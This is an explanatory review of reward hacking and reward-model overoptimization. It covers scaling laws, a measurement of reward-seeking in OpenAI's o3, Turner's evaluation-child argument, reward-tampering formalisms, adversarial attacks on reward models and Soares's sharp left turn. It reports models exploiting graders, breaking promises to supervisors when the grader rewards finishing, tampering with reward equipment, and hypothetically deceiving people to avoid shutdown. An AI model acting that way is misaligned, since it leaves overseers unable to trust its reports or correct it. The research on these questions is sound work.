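For best-of-*n* selection, *K* has a simple formula. Rank all possible outputs by proxy score on a scale from 0 to 1. A single random output is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale, while the best of *n* lands at rank *u* with density *nu*^(*n*−1). The average of the logarithm of that density is

$$K_n=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This gives 0.19 for the better of two answers, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 8.0 for the best of 8,192. Once *n* is large, each doubling adds only about 0.7.

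Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used this scale in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge enough outputs would have been too expensive, so a fixed "gold" reward model took the place of human judgement. It labelled the comparisons from which smaller proxy models learned. As pressure on a proxy increased, the gold reward first rose and then fell. With *d* = √*K*, the curves were close to

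$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where RL is reinforcement learning, *α* sets how fast the reward rises at first, and *β* how quickly the improvement wears off. With invented values of *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.2, the best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = 2.5, or about 1,400 candidates. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula also fits methods that train directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model to exploit.

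Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They assume that true rewards are normal with standard deviation *σ*, that a proxy learns from *M* comparisons, and that a share *p* of all possible responses is relevant to a given prompt. Whatever the method, the gain over the original model is then at most

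$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}} .$$

The second term arises because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* responses. The data contain no information about any other response, so the best estimate of its value is the average. One can therefore expect to do no better than the best of those 2*M*.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, *M*, from 600 to 300,000 and selected from up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The peak gold reward was nearly linear in √(log *M*), although for the smallest proxy a line in log *M* fitted almost as well. If the gain is proportional to √(log *M*), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only 40%.

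The useful amount of pressure, *K*, should therefore grow roughly as log *M*. Since *K* is about log *n* − 1, the number of candidates worth comparing can grow at most about as fast as the amount of data. The theorem limits the possible gain but doesn't imply a fall after the peak. In the model, if the proxy equaled the expected true reward given the data, the gain would level off instead.

In recent reinforcement learning experiments, scores from a judge not used in training sometimes peak early. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to satisfy written checklists, with a cheap language model as the judge. Every 20 steps, both this judge and a stronger one that cost 20 times as much graded the same answers to questions from outside the training set. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240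 of 600, then declined, while the cheap judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score peaked near step 200, then fell by 21.5 percentage points.

The questions were unfamiliar, so distribution shift may have contributed. But both judges graded the same answers, so a shift alone doesn't explain why one score rose while the other fell. A fixed bias in the stronger judge can't explain it either, since that would move the whole curve up or down without changing its shape. Yang and colleagues concede that a judge whose errors change as the model changes could still mislead them.

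As a simple remedy, they also tried ignoring a random 30% to 50% of each checklist at every step, so that no single item was a dependable target. On the science questions, the peak still came near step 200, but the fall after it shrank to 18.0 points when they dropped about 30% of the items and 16.4 when they dropped about 50%. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback also slows the decline, although each round helps less than the last.

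Sometimes optimizing a reward hardly improves performance at all. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) examined reward models that score each step of a solution. Training against one of them raised the reward from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while the share of correct answers stayed near zero. With another, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy dropped to 0%. In one analysis, rephrasing the solutions removed about 43% of the gain in reward, so that part came from style. With so few correct answers, the rest can't have come from better mathematics.

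*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes true reward as inevitably rising and then falling as optimization pressure increases, for a broad class of selection methods. This seems too strong. The claim appears to rest on *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), which calls its theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking" but lists four possible curves: true reward may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. The curve depends on the proxy, and a developer needs some measure of true value, if only on a sample, to find out which one applies.

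### Pressure that changes the model

Best-of-*n* selection applies optimization pressure when the model acts and leaves the model's weights unchanged. If it goes wrong, the developer can compare fewer candidates next time. Training applies pressure to the weights, so its effects remain after the grader is removed.

Aouad and colleagues found the same scaling for best-of-*n* and for an idealized form of reinforcement learning. But this idealization only reweights answers the original model already gives, and they leave actual training for future work. During training, a model can learn things that reweighting doesn't capture, including that a grader exists and which answers it scores highly. Gao and colleagues did not expect their models to be capable of adversarial Goodhart, in which the model actively manipulates the proxy, and they cautioned that their curves might no longer hold for models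 that were.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether training teaches a model to pursue the grader's approval. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. As with the coin at the end of the level, such a model looks the same as one with the intended aim as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

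To separate the two, they fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents such as news articles and textbooks. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer another. For the other copy, the preferences were the other way round. If *R* is how often a copy writes in style *f*, the measure is

$$R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{users don't})-R(\text{users want } f,\ \text{grader doesn't}).$$

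A positive result means that the model follows the grader's preference over the opposing party's. The test needs an opposing party because a model that learns only about the grader's taste might infer that users share it, and adopt the style to please them.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model at later stages sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. The measure changed comparatively little for conflicts between two of those other parties. The trend was clear on some sets of tasks and mixed on others.

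They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Stage of training | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model broke such promises at a rate close to 87% before it read any of the documents, so the documents didn't make it dishonest. It mostly stopped breaking them when it came to believe that the grader valued honesty. A developer who saw only the 9% might conclude that the model was honest.

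The method may be biased towards the grader. When Højmark and colleagues tried it on models they had trained to please a particular party, it usually identified the right one. But it slightly favoured the grader in three of four tests of a model trained to please users, which they attribute to that model's training. If the method does lean towards the grader, the absolute levels are doubtful, but the increase from early to late stages is harder to dismiss. The researchers also considered whether models from later stages absorb the documents better or reason for longer, and concluded that neither explains the trend.

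But this effect was found in only one training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports a failed attempt to replicate it in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The attempt was a course project, and Olmo may have had too little training of the relevant kind, but the failure is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning has this effect.

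### What varied training favours

One explanation for the trend in o3 is that pleasing the grader works on every kind of task. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that training may reinforce widely applicable patterns of thought in more circumstances than narrow ones. Suppose a developer can run 10,000 training attempts, divided evenly among the kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind gets 1,000 chances to be reinforced if there are 10 kinds, but only 10 chances if there are 1,000. Pleasing the grader gets all 10,000 chances in both cases, if what a model learns about it on one task carries over fully to the others.

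*Physics of RL*, a post from early 2026, turns this into a toy model. On each attempt, the system either reasons about the grader or doesn't, and it gets better at whichever approach it uses. Reasoning about the grader spreads if it earns more reward. The model predicts that it can become dominant even if it is very rare at first, provided the training is varied enough. The model assumes that reasoning about the grader gives an advantage on average at first and carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills. It also assumes that practice at one approach doesn't improve the other, which the post calls unrealistic.

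One commenter noted that arithmetic also carries over well between tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training should therefore favour general skills of every kind, including those the developers want. The argument gives a reason to expect reward-seeking over narrow tricks, but not over an equally general habit of doing what the user intends. Which of those two training favours depends on how often the grader rewards something other than what the user intends.

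In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and others from four organisations published a more general framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It describes the training pressures that make a trait more or less common in measurable quantities, and they checked it on several models and training set-ups. They think such measurements give researchers a shared basis for testing arguments about how traits spread, most of which are still qualitative.

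If varied training favours reward-seeking, as the toy model predicts, that complicates the usual remedy for goal misgeneralization, which is to make training more varied. Moving the coin in a few training levels worked because it broke the link between the coin and the end of the level. More variety breaks more such links, but every training environment still has a grader. To separate the grader's approval from the intended aim, developers need cases in which the two conflict and training rewards the intended aim. Since training by definition rewards whatever the grader approves, developers would have to correct the grader in those cases. A model that anticipates the correction could still be seeking reward.

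## Whether an AI system is an adversary to its own objective

A model that learns what its grader rewards is much like an attacker who studies a defence. Some researchers therefore treat alignment as an adversarial robustness problem in which the AI system attacks its own objective. If they are right, a grader that is accurate on ordinary outputs is not enough, and developers need the kind of worst-case guarantees that nobody has for large models.

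### Where the attacker comes from

Soon after ChatGPT became popular, someone on an online forum asked why the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to withstand an adversary. A public chatbot's safety properties need to, because some of its users try to break it. But a system that tries to break its own safety properties is already unsafe, so the questioner thought its designers must have made their real mistake elsewhere.

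In the main account, the attacker is the agent's own planner. Suppose an agent has three trained networks. One proposes actions, another predicts their consequences, and a value network scores the predicted outcomes. The planner searches many sequences of actions and picks the one with the highest score. If the value network gives some bad outcomes very high scores, the search will tend to find them.

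This can happen without any hostile aim. Another participant compared it to a role-playing game in which the players discover that bread, garlic and a weak healing potion make an enormous explosion. Their search for strong moves ruins the final battle, even though they aren't the game master's enemies. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the same point about computer security, where it is much harder to keep a system out of strange states when something selects for them than when they come up only by accident.

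The main answer exempted language models, which at the time mostly imitated text and had no planner. The case for that exemption is weaker now that developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models for long tasks.

### Optimizers and adversaries

Another comment in the thread distinguished two meanings of "adversarially robust." The term suggests resistance to someone who raises the proxy while lowering the true value. Often, though, people only need strong selection for the proxy to still select reasonably well for the true value, which is a weaker requirement.

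Let *U(x)* be the proxy score of a plan *x* and *V(x)* its true value. An optimizer picks the plan with the highest *U*. An adversary who has to get a plan past a check with threshold *t* instead solves

$$\min_x V(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad U(x)\ge t .$$

Suppose there are three plans, and the check requires a score of at least 8.

| Plan | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 |
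| B | 9 | 3 |
| C | 8.5 | −50 |

The optimizer picks B, which is disappointing but has the highest score. It therefore never picks C, the disastrous option that the adversary picks.

If every plan passes the check, so does the top-scoring one. As with other worst-case guarantees, a grader that withstands the adversary therefore also withstands the optimizer on the same set of plans, but the reverse may not be true.

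In the earlier model of rare, enormous grading errors, extreme selection did much less harm than an adversary would. It brought the chosen candidate's true value down to that of a random candidate, whereas an adversary would pick the worst candidate that the grader overrates.

An optimizer can act just as an adversary would when the proxy and the true value compete for the same resources. Suppose a factory has 100 hours of labour and a grader that can't tell diamonds from fakes. A diamond takes one hour to make and a fake takes half an hour. The highest score comes from making 200 fakes and no diamonds, which is also what an adversary would choose. Each hour spent on diamonds lowers the achievable score, so the optimizer makes none, even though it isn't trying to reduce their number.

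Calling the planner an adversary requires a further premise about where the grader's errors lie, namely that the highest-scoring plans are about as bad as the worst plans that score well. Competition for resources is one reason to expect this, and it seems a fairly common one, but the premise does not follow from the fact that the planner optimizes.

### Designing the conflict away

The questioner thinks that a system which looks for ways around its safety measures reflects an earlier mistake. This view resembles the *Non-adversarial principle* on Arbital, a reference site on alignment. According to that principle, an AI system and its operators should by design never come into conflict, and designers should never run a computation that searches for ways to hurt them. Nor should they build one part of a system to counteract another.

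If designers don't want a system to use the internet, they should first consider how to build one that wouldn't try. They may still disconnect it, as engineers put a containment shell around a nuclear reactor that they don't expect to melt down. But if their plan relies on the system searching for an escape and finding none, they must have thought of every route the search might consider. Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* therefore recommends either giving the system aims that make its search of a domain safe or keeping it from searching there at all.

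Nobody knows how to do this in general. The site's standard example is an agent whose task is to fetch coffee, which it can't do once it is shut down. If the designers make it value having a shutdown button, it gains a reason to stop people from pressing it. If they make it accept a shutdown whenever people want one, it gains a reason to influence what people want. If they make it shut down as soon as the button is pressed, it may first build a second agent to fetch the coffee. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* compares the strain on designers to the strain in cryptography, where people defend against an intelligent opponent. Designers may have to think of a system as an adversary even when they don't intend it to be one.

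### Evaluation-child and value-child

The alignment researcher Alex Turner instead proposes that developers avoid building planners that maximize a grader's output. Turner accepts that such a planner will look for the grader's errors, and doubts that anyone can build a grader that withstands this, but thinks the problem is specific to that design.

In that design, *grader optimization*, an actor proposes plans, a grader scores them, and the actor pursues mainly or only the score. The grader can be a person, a model of a person, or a formula inside the agent. The term describes what the trained agent pursues, whether or not developers used a grader to train it. A person would be a grader optimizer if their only goal in life were to find the plan they would rate as most fun, but not if they thought of five ways to spend a day with their brother and picked the one that sounded most fun.

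Turner illustrates the difference with a mother whose child is misbehaving at school. She can change the child's motives in one of two ways. *Evaluation-child* cares about doing whatever his mother would evaluate as working hard and behaving well. *Value-child* cares about working hard and behaving well.

At first the two act alike. Then evaluation-child gets a little smarter and notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher, so she scores plans slightly higher if they involve time near the gym. He starts working a little less and spending more time there. Once he is much smarter, he studies his model of her judgment and finds that a certain pattern of scribbles on a blackboard, seen with his head at a certain angle, makes the model return a score of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. After that, his behaviour has nothing to do with school. Value-child has no reason to look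 for such a plan, and he drops any plan that he predicts will involve no hard work.

Value-child's values don't have to be right in every conceivable situation. Turner describes a value as a large collection of small influences on decisions, each active in certain circumstances. A person who likes sweets has thousands of these influences, and would still like sweets after losing a few. But a single badly overrated plan can be enough to make a grader optimizer fail, because it searches for the plan its grader rates highest.

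An agent that can think about its own thinking also has a reason to protect its judgment. If it values diamonds, it can predict that searching for plans that merely fool it would produce few diamonds, so it doesn't run that search. Similarly, if a genie offered a book written to convince readers as strongly as possible that it contained the solution to some problem, a sensible person who read it would not treat their own conviction as evidence that it did.

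The amount of search matters too. If the grader hugely overrates one plan in 10,000, as in the earlier model, an agent that considers only ten random plans has about a 0.1% chance of finding an overrated one. But real agents don't draw plans at random. If training has taught an agent to think of plans that exploit the grader's errors, all ten may do so.

Turner also points out that grader optimization fails for simple goals, such as planting flowers or moving a strawberry, as well as for complicated human values. If a powerful enough search defeats the grader whatever the goal, the complexity of human values can't be the main obstacle.

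### Whether values escape the problem

One critic replied that Turner's objection applies only to simple graders that nobody updates and that face an enormous range of plans. A better grader could learn from its mistakes and mark down plans that seem suspicious. The critic also thought that the conflict remains when the agent acts from values, because the agent's concept of a diamond may differ from the programmer's. The agent may then fill its warehouses with something the programmer wouldn't call a diamond, and consider this a clever production method when the programmer would consider it an exploit.

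Another critic asked how the mother would get value-child. She might instead get a child who values difficult work and enrols in harder and harder courses while his grades fall. Developers who reward an agent for diamonds might accidentally reward it for a few photographs of diamonds, or for thoughts about pretty, transparent rocks. The agent could then competently fill the world with photographs or quartz. This would be goal misgeneralization, which doesn't require the agent to search for flaws in a grader.

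Turner's defenders answered that evaluation-child has a reason to manipulate his mother even if she gives him exactly the motives she intended, whereas value-child has none. The critic replied that if everything went to plan, the grader would also be perfect, and there would be nothing to exploit. In a fair comparison, both designs go slightly wrong, so evaluation-child manipulates his mother and value-child competes with her for whatever he needs.

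The argument that every planner is an adversary has a real gap, because an agent will exploit a flaw in its own judgment only if it also selects for what the flaw produces. But Turner's proposal moves the demand for robustness from the agent's planning to its training, where people still have to reward the right things. The proposal is safer only if slightly wrong values usually lead to only slightly worse outcomes, and nobody in the exchange showed that they do.

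Part of the dispute is about how training affects a habit of trying odd tricks. Suppose the planner finds a flaw in the value network about every 100 training steps, and people's corrections take 50 steps to fix it. Until the flaw is fixed, it rewards the habit. The corrections change the value network but not the habit, so the habit might survive until the agent meets new situations with new flaws. The opposing view is that training doesn't strengthen the habit on balance, but steadily strengthens ordinary diamond-making, which takes over. Neither side offered an experiment. In the later tests of o3, the model increasingly favored its grader over its users as training went on, so training seems to have moved it toward evaluation-child on at least some tasks.

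### A formal version, and where it breaks

*The Hammer and the Nuke*, a post on a personal blog, tries to turn the analogy between robustness and alignment into mathematics, with unusually explicit steps. Its subject is *reward tampering*, in which an agent interferes with whatever produces its reward instead of doing its task.

Textbook reinforcement learning treats the reward as a formula that the agent can't touch. In reality the reward is a number in a piece of hardware, which is part of the world. The post therefore splits the state of the world *s* into the part that concerns the task, *s*_env, and the physical reward equipment. The reward that the agent observes after an action *a* is

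$$\tilde R(s,a)=R(s_{\text{env}},a)+\nu(s,a),$$

where *R* is the reward for the task and *ν* is the error that tampering introduces, which is zero if the equipment is intact. An agent that maximizes observed reward maximizes the sum of the two, and has no reason to prefer one to the other.

In the usual theory of robustness to corrupted rewards, an attacker chooses *ν* from a fixed set 𝒩 to hurt the agent. The designer solves the first of the two problems below, where *π* is the agent's policy. The post argues that the tampering agent solves the second.

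$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal N}\;\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t (R_t+\nu_t)\Big]\qquad\qquad \max_\pi\;\max_{\nu\in\mathcal N_\pi}\;\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t (R_t+\nu_t)\Big]$$

The minimum has become a maximum, and the errors the agent can reach now depend on its policy.

The second formula is just another way to write "maximize observed reward". Fixing the policy and the physics also fixes the distribution of *ν*, so the inner maximum is taken over only one option. The formula also assumes that a trained agent does maximize observed reward, which Turner's distinction calls into question.

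The post's first conclusion, that worst-case guarantees don't prevent tampering, is sound. Suppose an honest policy earns 10 and an attacker can take away at most 2, so the policy always earns at least 8. Another policy also always earns at least 8, but earns 1,000 if it gets the chance to overwrite its reward. Both have the same guarantee, so the guarantee gives no reason to choose the honest one.

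The second conclusion is that a different kind of robustness does carry over. The post calls a policy *tampering-invariant* if it chooses the same actions whatever state the reward equipment is in. Tampering doesn't change what an agent with such a policy does, so the post argues that the agent has no incentive to tamper.

This step fails because a policy can ignore what the reward register holds and still tamper with it. For example, an agent might choose at each step between working, for a reward of 1, and firing a pulse that sets the register to 100 for that step. A policy that always fires the pulse, whatever the register holds, is perfectly tampering-invariant, yet it earns 1,000 over ten steps, compared with 10 for honest work. Tampering raises the observed reward even if it doesn't change the agent's later behaviour, so an agent that maximizes observed reward still has a reason to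 tamper. Most policies trained by reinforcement learning never receive the reward as an input, so they already satisfy the definition, but they still learn to exploit their graders.

The post uses this step to recommend research on *certified* robustness, but existing certificates mostly cover small changes to an input and wouldn't rule out the pulse either. A proposal that the post credits to Tom Everitt and others looks more promising. The agent judges possible futures by its current reward function, so tampering with the register doesn't raise a future's score. This makes the agent's evaluation insensitive to tampering, whereas the post's definition concerns the agent's choice of actions. The agent also resembles value-child, who wouldn't count a plan to confuse his mother as hard work.

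The author of the post admits several limits:

- An agent that never tampers still pursues *R*, which may be a poor proxy for what people want.
- Nobody knows how to specify which physical states make up the reward equipment, and the agent may be able to tamper with that boundary too.
- The model leaves out agents that rewrite their own policy or build successors with other goals.
- The problem with policy-dependent errors may be too hard to compute, so methods that work against an outside attacker may not scale to it.

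### Vulnerable helpers and vulnerable main systems

The post also argues that robustness is necessary for alignment, because an agent whose senses can be fooled will act on a false picture of the world. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* weakens this claim by distinguishing the *main system*, which acts in the world, from *helpers*, the systems that developers use to train or check it, such as a reward model. FAR.AI worries more about vulnerable helpers, because a main system that can exploit one may end up with the wrong aims. If the main system has the right aims but outsiders can trick it, that isn't necessarily dangerous, especially if it can find and repair its own weaknesses.

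Researchers gave several approaches to alignment subjective ratings for how able the main system would be to exploit the helper and how much incentive it would have to do so.

| Approach | Ability | Incentive | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge difficult work | Medium | High | High |
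| Imitation of human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Amplified imitation, in which a model answers hard questions with the help of its own copies | High | Low | Medium |
| Tools that only audit the finished system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The incentive to exploit the helper is high when its output is the training signal, because training directly favours whatever raises that output. The main system doesn't need to be clever or even have goals, since the training process can find the exploits. An auditing tool is safer, but only while developers use it sparingly. If they change the training and try again each time a model fails the audit, they select for models that pass, including those that pass for the wrong reasons.

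A fragile helper might not matter much if people recognise bad outputs in time to correct it. When a model starts to exploit a reward model, people can mark down the bad outputs and retrain the reward model. Greater robustness would then seem only to reduce the number of retraining rounds. But people don't always recognise bad outputs in time. FAR.AI mentions a training process that learned to appear to grasp an object without grasping it.

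In 2023, researchers at FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that adversarial robustness would be solved before transformative AI arrives, a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it would never be solved. By "solved" they meant only that nobody could in practice exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. Given these odds, they preferred methods that tolerate vulnerable helper systems, for example by isolating the helpers from the main system or by using several different checks so that one exploit doesn't defeat them all.

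### Training reward models against attack

If an AI system in training acts as an adversary to its reward model, a reward model trained against attacks should withstand more optimization. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*.

They used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model that writes answers which one reward model overrates. With *R*₁ for the score from the target, *R*₂ for the score from a second reward model, and *T* for the target's average score on ordinary answers to the same prompt, the attacker's reward was

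$$R_1-\lambda R_2\quad\text{if } R_1>T,$$

and something lower otherwise. They tried values of 8 to 12 for *λ*, so the attacker had a strong reason to write answers that the second model disliked. This is an adversary in the strict sense, since it keeps the proxy high while pushing down an estimate of true value.

For comparison, they trained an ordinary model to maximize the target's score, continuing for three times as many steps as gave the best results. They then paired answers and counted a success whenever the target scored one answer higher and the judges preferred the other. Four people judged 50 samples from each method.

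| Target | Success of ordinary optimization | Success of the attacker | A weakness the attacker found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 20% | 100% | Answers that just repeat the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 24% | 83% | Gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 18% | 79% | Answers without punctuation |

The optimizer and the adversary thus tested the same grader in very different ways. In a simulated setting where another reward model stood in for human judgment, Bukharin and colleagues noticed that the over-optimized model often still wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier work that models trained on a reward mostly exploit superficial features of meaningful text, such as length.

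Next, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of the attacker's answers to the training data as examples of bad answers and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the same method of attack no longer worked. Models trained on the hardened reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as models trained on an ordinary one. In the simulated setting, their best performance was only slightly higher, so the retraining mainly delayed the decline.

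The whole procedure took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for the standard one. Adding many more than 1,000 attacks made results worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar. The method also finds errors only where two reward models disagree, so it misses any that they share. A method that needs less compute, using random answers to other prompts as bad examples, also did quite well, which suggests that part of the benefit doesn't require an adversary.

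*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) keeps the defender in place during training. A "Hacker" model learns to exploit the reward model while an "Auditor" learns to detect the exploits, and the Auditor then reduces the reward for any answer it flags. But this makes the Auditor part of the grader, and a model in training can gain as much by fooling the Auditor as by fooling the original reward model.

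*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) examines whether training against one attack helps against others. Some of the attacks repeatedly edited a bad answer to make it outscore a good one, using up to 512 steps and 256 candidates per step. Another inserted an unrelated sentence into a good answer and succeeded if the score rose. The table gives success rates against a reward model with 3 billion parameters.

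| Training of the reward model | Typing errors and word swaps | Swaps guided by the model's own weights | Natural-looking word swaps | Unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Against weight-guided swaps only | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Against inserted sentences only | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Against several attacks together | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

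Training against swaps did little to stop inserted sentences. Training against inserted sentences helped somewhat against swaps, but hardly reduced the success of natural-looking ones. Even after training against both, natural-looking swaps succeeded 97% of the time, although they needed 83 steps on average instead of 49.

Tamber and colleagues then used larger reward models to train a language model with 8 billion parameters. Another language model judged its answers to about 1,800 prompts. With a weak penalty on drift from the original model, the judge chose the version trained on the hardened reward model in 46.3% of comparisons and the version trained on the unhardened one in 42.6%. With a stronger penalty, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. The differences are small but statistically significant. A more strongly hardened reward model gave similar improvements despite being less accurate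 than the unhardened one on ordinary comparisons, so greater accuracy can't fully explain them.

The models trained on hardened reward models also drifted less from the original. That is consistent with less exploitation, but it also means the two kinds of reward model were under unequal optimization pressure, as measured by KL divergence. Comparing them at the same divergence would show more clearly whether the hardened reward model withstands more optimization or merely causes less of it. Bukharin and colleagues' longer training runs are better evidence on that question.

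## Robustness to growth in capability

A reward model hardened against current language models may still fail against future, more capable ones. *Robustness to Scale* (Garrabrant, 2018) named this concern. A proposal for an AI system is robust to scale if it keeps working, or at least fails gracefully, when the system's capabilities change.

What has to be robust here is a design or a method, such as a way of training or overseeing systems, because the more capable system may share no weights with the old one. Let *L(m, k)* be the loss when they apply the method *m* to a system of capability *k*, and let *k*₀ be the highest capability they have tested. Robustness to scaling up, as far as some limit *K*, is then the claim that

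$$L(m,k)\;\le\;\tau\quad\text{for every } k \text{ from } k_0 \text{ to } K .$$

All the available evidence comes from systems at or below *k*₀.

### Up, down and relative to each other

A design is robust to *scaling up* if it doesn't rely on the AI being too weak to do harm. Garrabrant suggests checking this by imagining that the AI actually maximized whatever it is optimizing for. For example, developers may expect an AI to do a task in a certain way, but a cleverer version may find a disastrous way that they never considered. Or they may add restrictions so that the AI's best route to its goal has a side effect they like, but a more capable version may get around the restrictions.

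Robustness to *scaling down* means that a design doesn't rely on the AI being powerful enough. Garrabrant's example is an AI that predicts people's judgments and does only what the predicted people would approve of. This might be fine if the predictions were perfect, but otherwise errors can multiply as the AI stacks many predicted people together, and it may end up pursuing a seemingly random goal. If a decision depends on a chain of 100 predictions, each independently right 99% of the time, the whole chain is right only 37% of the time. If each prediction is right 99.99% of the time, the chain is right 99% of the time.

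Robustness to *relative scale* means that a design doesn't rely on its parts being about equally powerful. Suppose one part suggests plans and another looks for problems in them. If only the first becomes more powerful, it may find plans that exploit the second part's weaknesses.

In a later comment, another researcher condensed the first two ideas into two questions: whether a design fails once the AI is perfectly optimal, and whether it works only then. These questions are easy to remember but leave out intermediate levels of capability, where an AI might be clever enough to find a loophole but not to understand why people would object. The same commenter doubted that relative scale is as fundamental as the first two ideas, since parts trained in the same way should end up similarly powerful. But developers often pair a large model with a much smaller or cheaper grader, so the problem seems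 common in practice.

Garrabrant accepts that people may have to rely on designs that are not very robust to scale, and says they should then be careful not to push those designs too far. Garrabrant also expects capabilities to grow a lot, perhaps quickly, which would make this difficult.

### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects most current alignment approaches to fail as systems scale up. *A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022) illustrates why with an imaginary company called OpenMind, which trains AI systems in many games and simulations. The systems readily learn to pursue objectives described in English, to let certain characters remove them from a game, and to refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft. They also answer moral questions as well as they answer any others. The company concludes from these results that alignment was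 easy.

Then one system becomes very good at things far outside its training. It still avoids convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely, as OpenMind trained it to, but its training to accept shutdown fails, and it begins to deceive people to keep running. Soares calls this the "sharp left turn". The argument has about six steps, which depend on several kinds of robustness.

| Step | What changes | Bridge premise |
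|---|---|---|
| 1. A system becomes highly capable in fields far from its training. | More capability, unfamiliar situations | Many different tasks teach the same general lessons about how to think. |
| 2. It gains options that it never had in training. | More capability, which creates unfamiliar situations | People don't check or restrict the new options first. |
| 3. It pursues something its developers did not intend. | Unfamiliar situations | Training did not settle its aims, and nothing in the new situations favours the intended ones. |
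| 4. It finds ways around trained limits, such as accepting shutdown. | Harder search | The limits are habits that get in the way of its aims, and staying on helps with most aims. |
| 5. When it examines itself, it keeps its aims and discards the limits. | Reflection | It judges its motives by the aims it already has, and the limits are not among them. |
| 6. Earlier success with alignment ends, and nobody can repair the system. | More capability | All this happens before people notice and correct it. |

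Soares supports steps 1 and 3 with one analogy. He describes good thinking as an "attractor well" that many kinds of training push a system into, because good thinking has a simple underlying logical structure. He argues that being good at thinking doesn't determine what a system uses its thinking for, and that no similar well draws its aims towards what people want.

Step 3 is goal misgeneralization. Experimenters have produced it in small agents, which shows that it can happen but is far from showing that it will happen by default. A reader of the post asked a good question about step 4. Even if accurate thinking and the coherent pursuit of goals share a deep structure, why should a system acquire both at about the same time? Matter and energy are also the same thing at a deep level, but people learned to produce huge amounts of energy without learning to produce huge amounts of matter.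 If scientific skill comes long before stubborn goal pursuit, people might get years of useful work from systems that still accept shutdown.

### What human evolution shows

Soares's main evidence for step 3 is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on more of their genes, a quantity called inclusive genetic fitness. Those ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. When their descendants became able to reason about fitness, they did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms so they could have sex without reproducing. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares gives food as another example. A taste for sugar and fat led our ancestors to eat healthily until people invented fast food.

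*Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, also by Soares, separates two claims. The first, which should be uncontroversial, is that people regularly trade fitness off against other things. The case for alarm depends on the second, more contested claim, that the future would not be particularly good if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include fitness.

Pope (2023) replies in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the human leap had a cause that AI development lacks. Animals learn throughout their lives, but most of what they learn is lost when they die. Assuming two brain updates per second and 20 years per generation, Pope calculates about 1.2 billion learning steps for every step of evolution. Once culture let people pass on even 1/10,000 of what they learned, knowledge could accumulate about 100,000 times as fast as genes could change.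 AI developers do not discard nearly all of what their systems learn, so there is no comparable waste for a future system to exploit.

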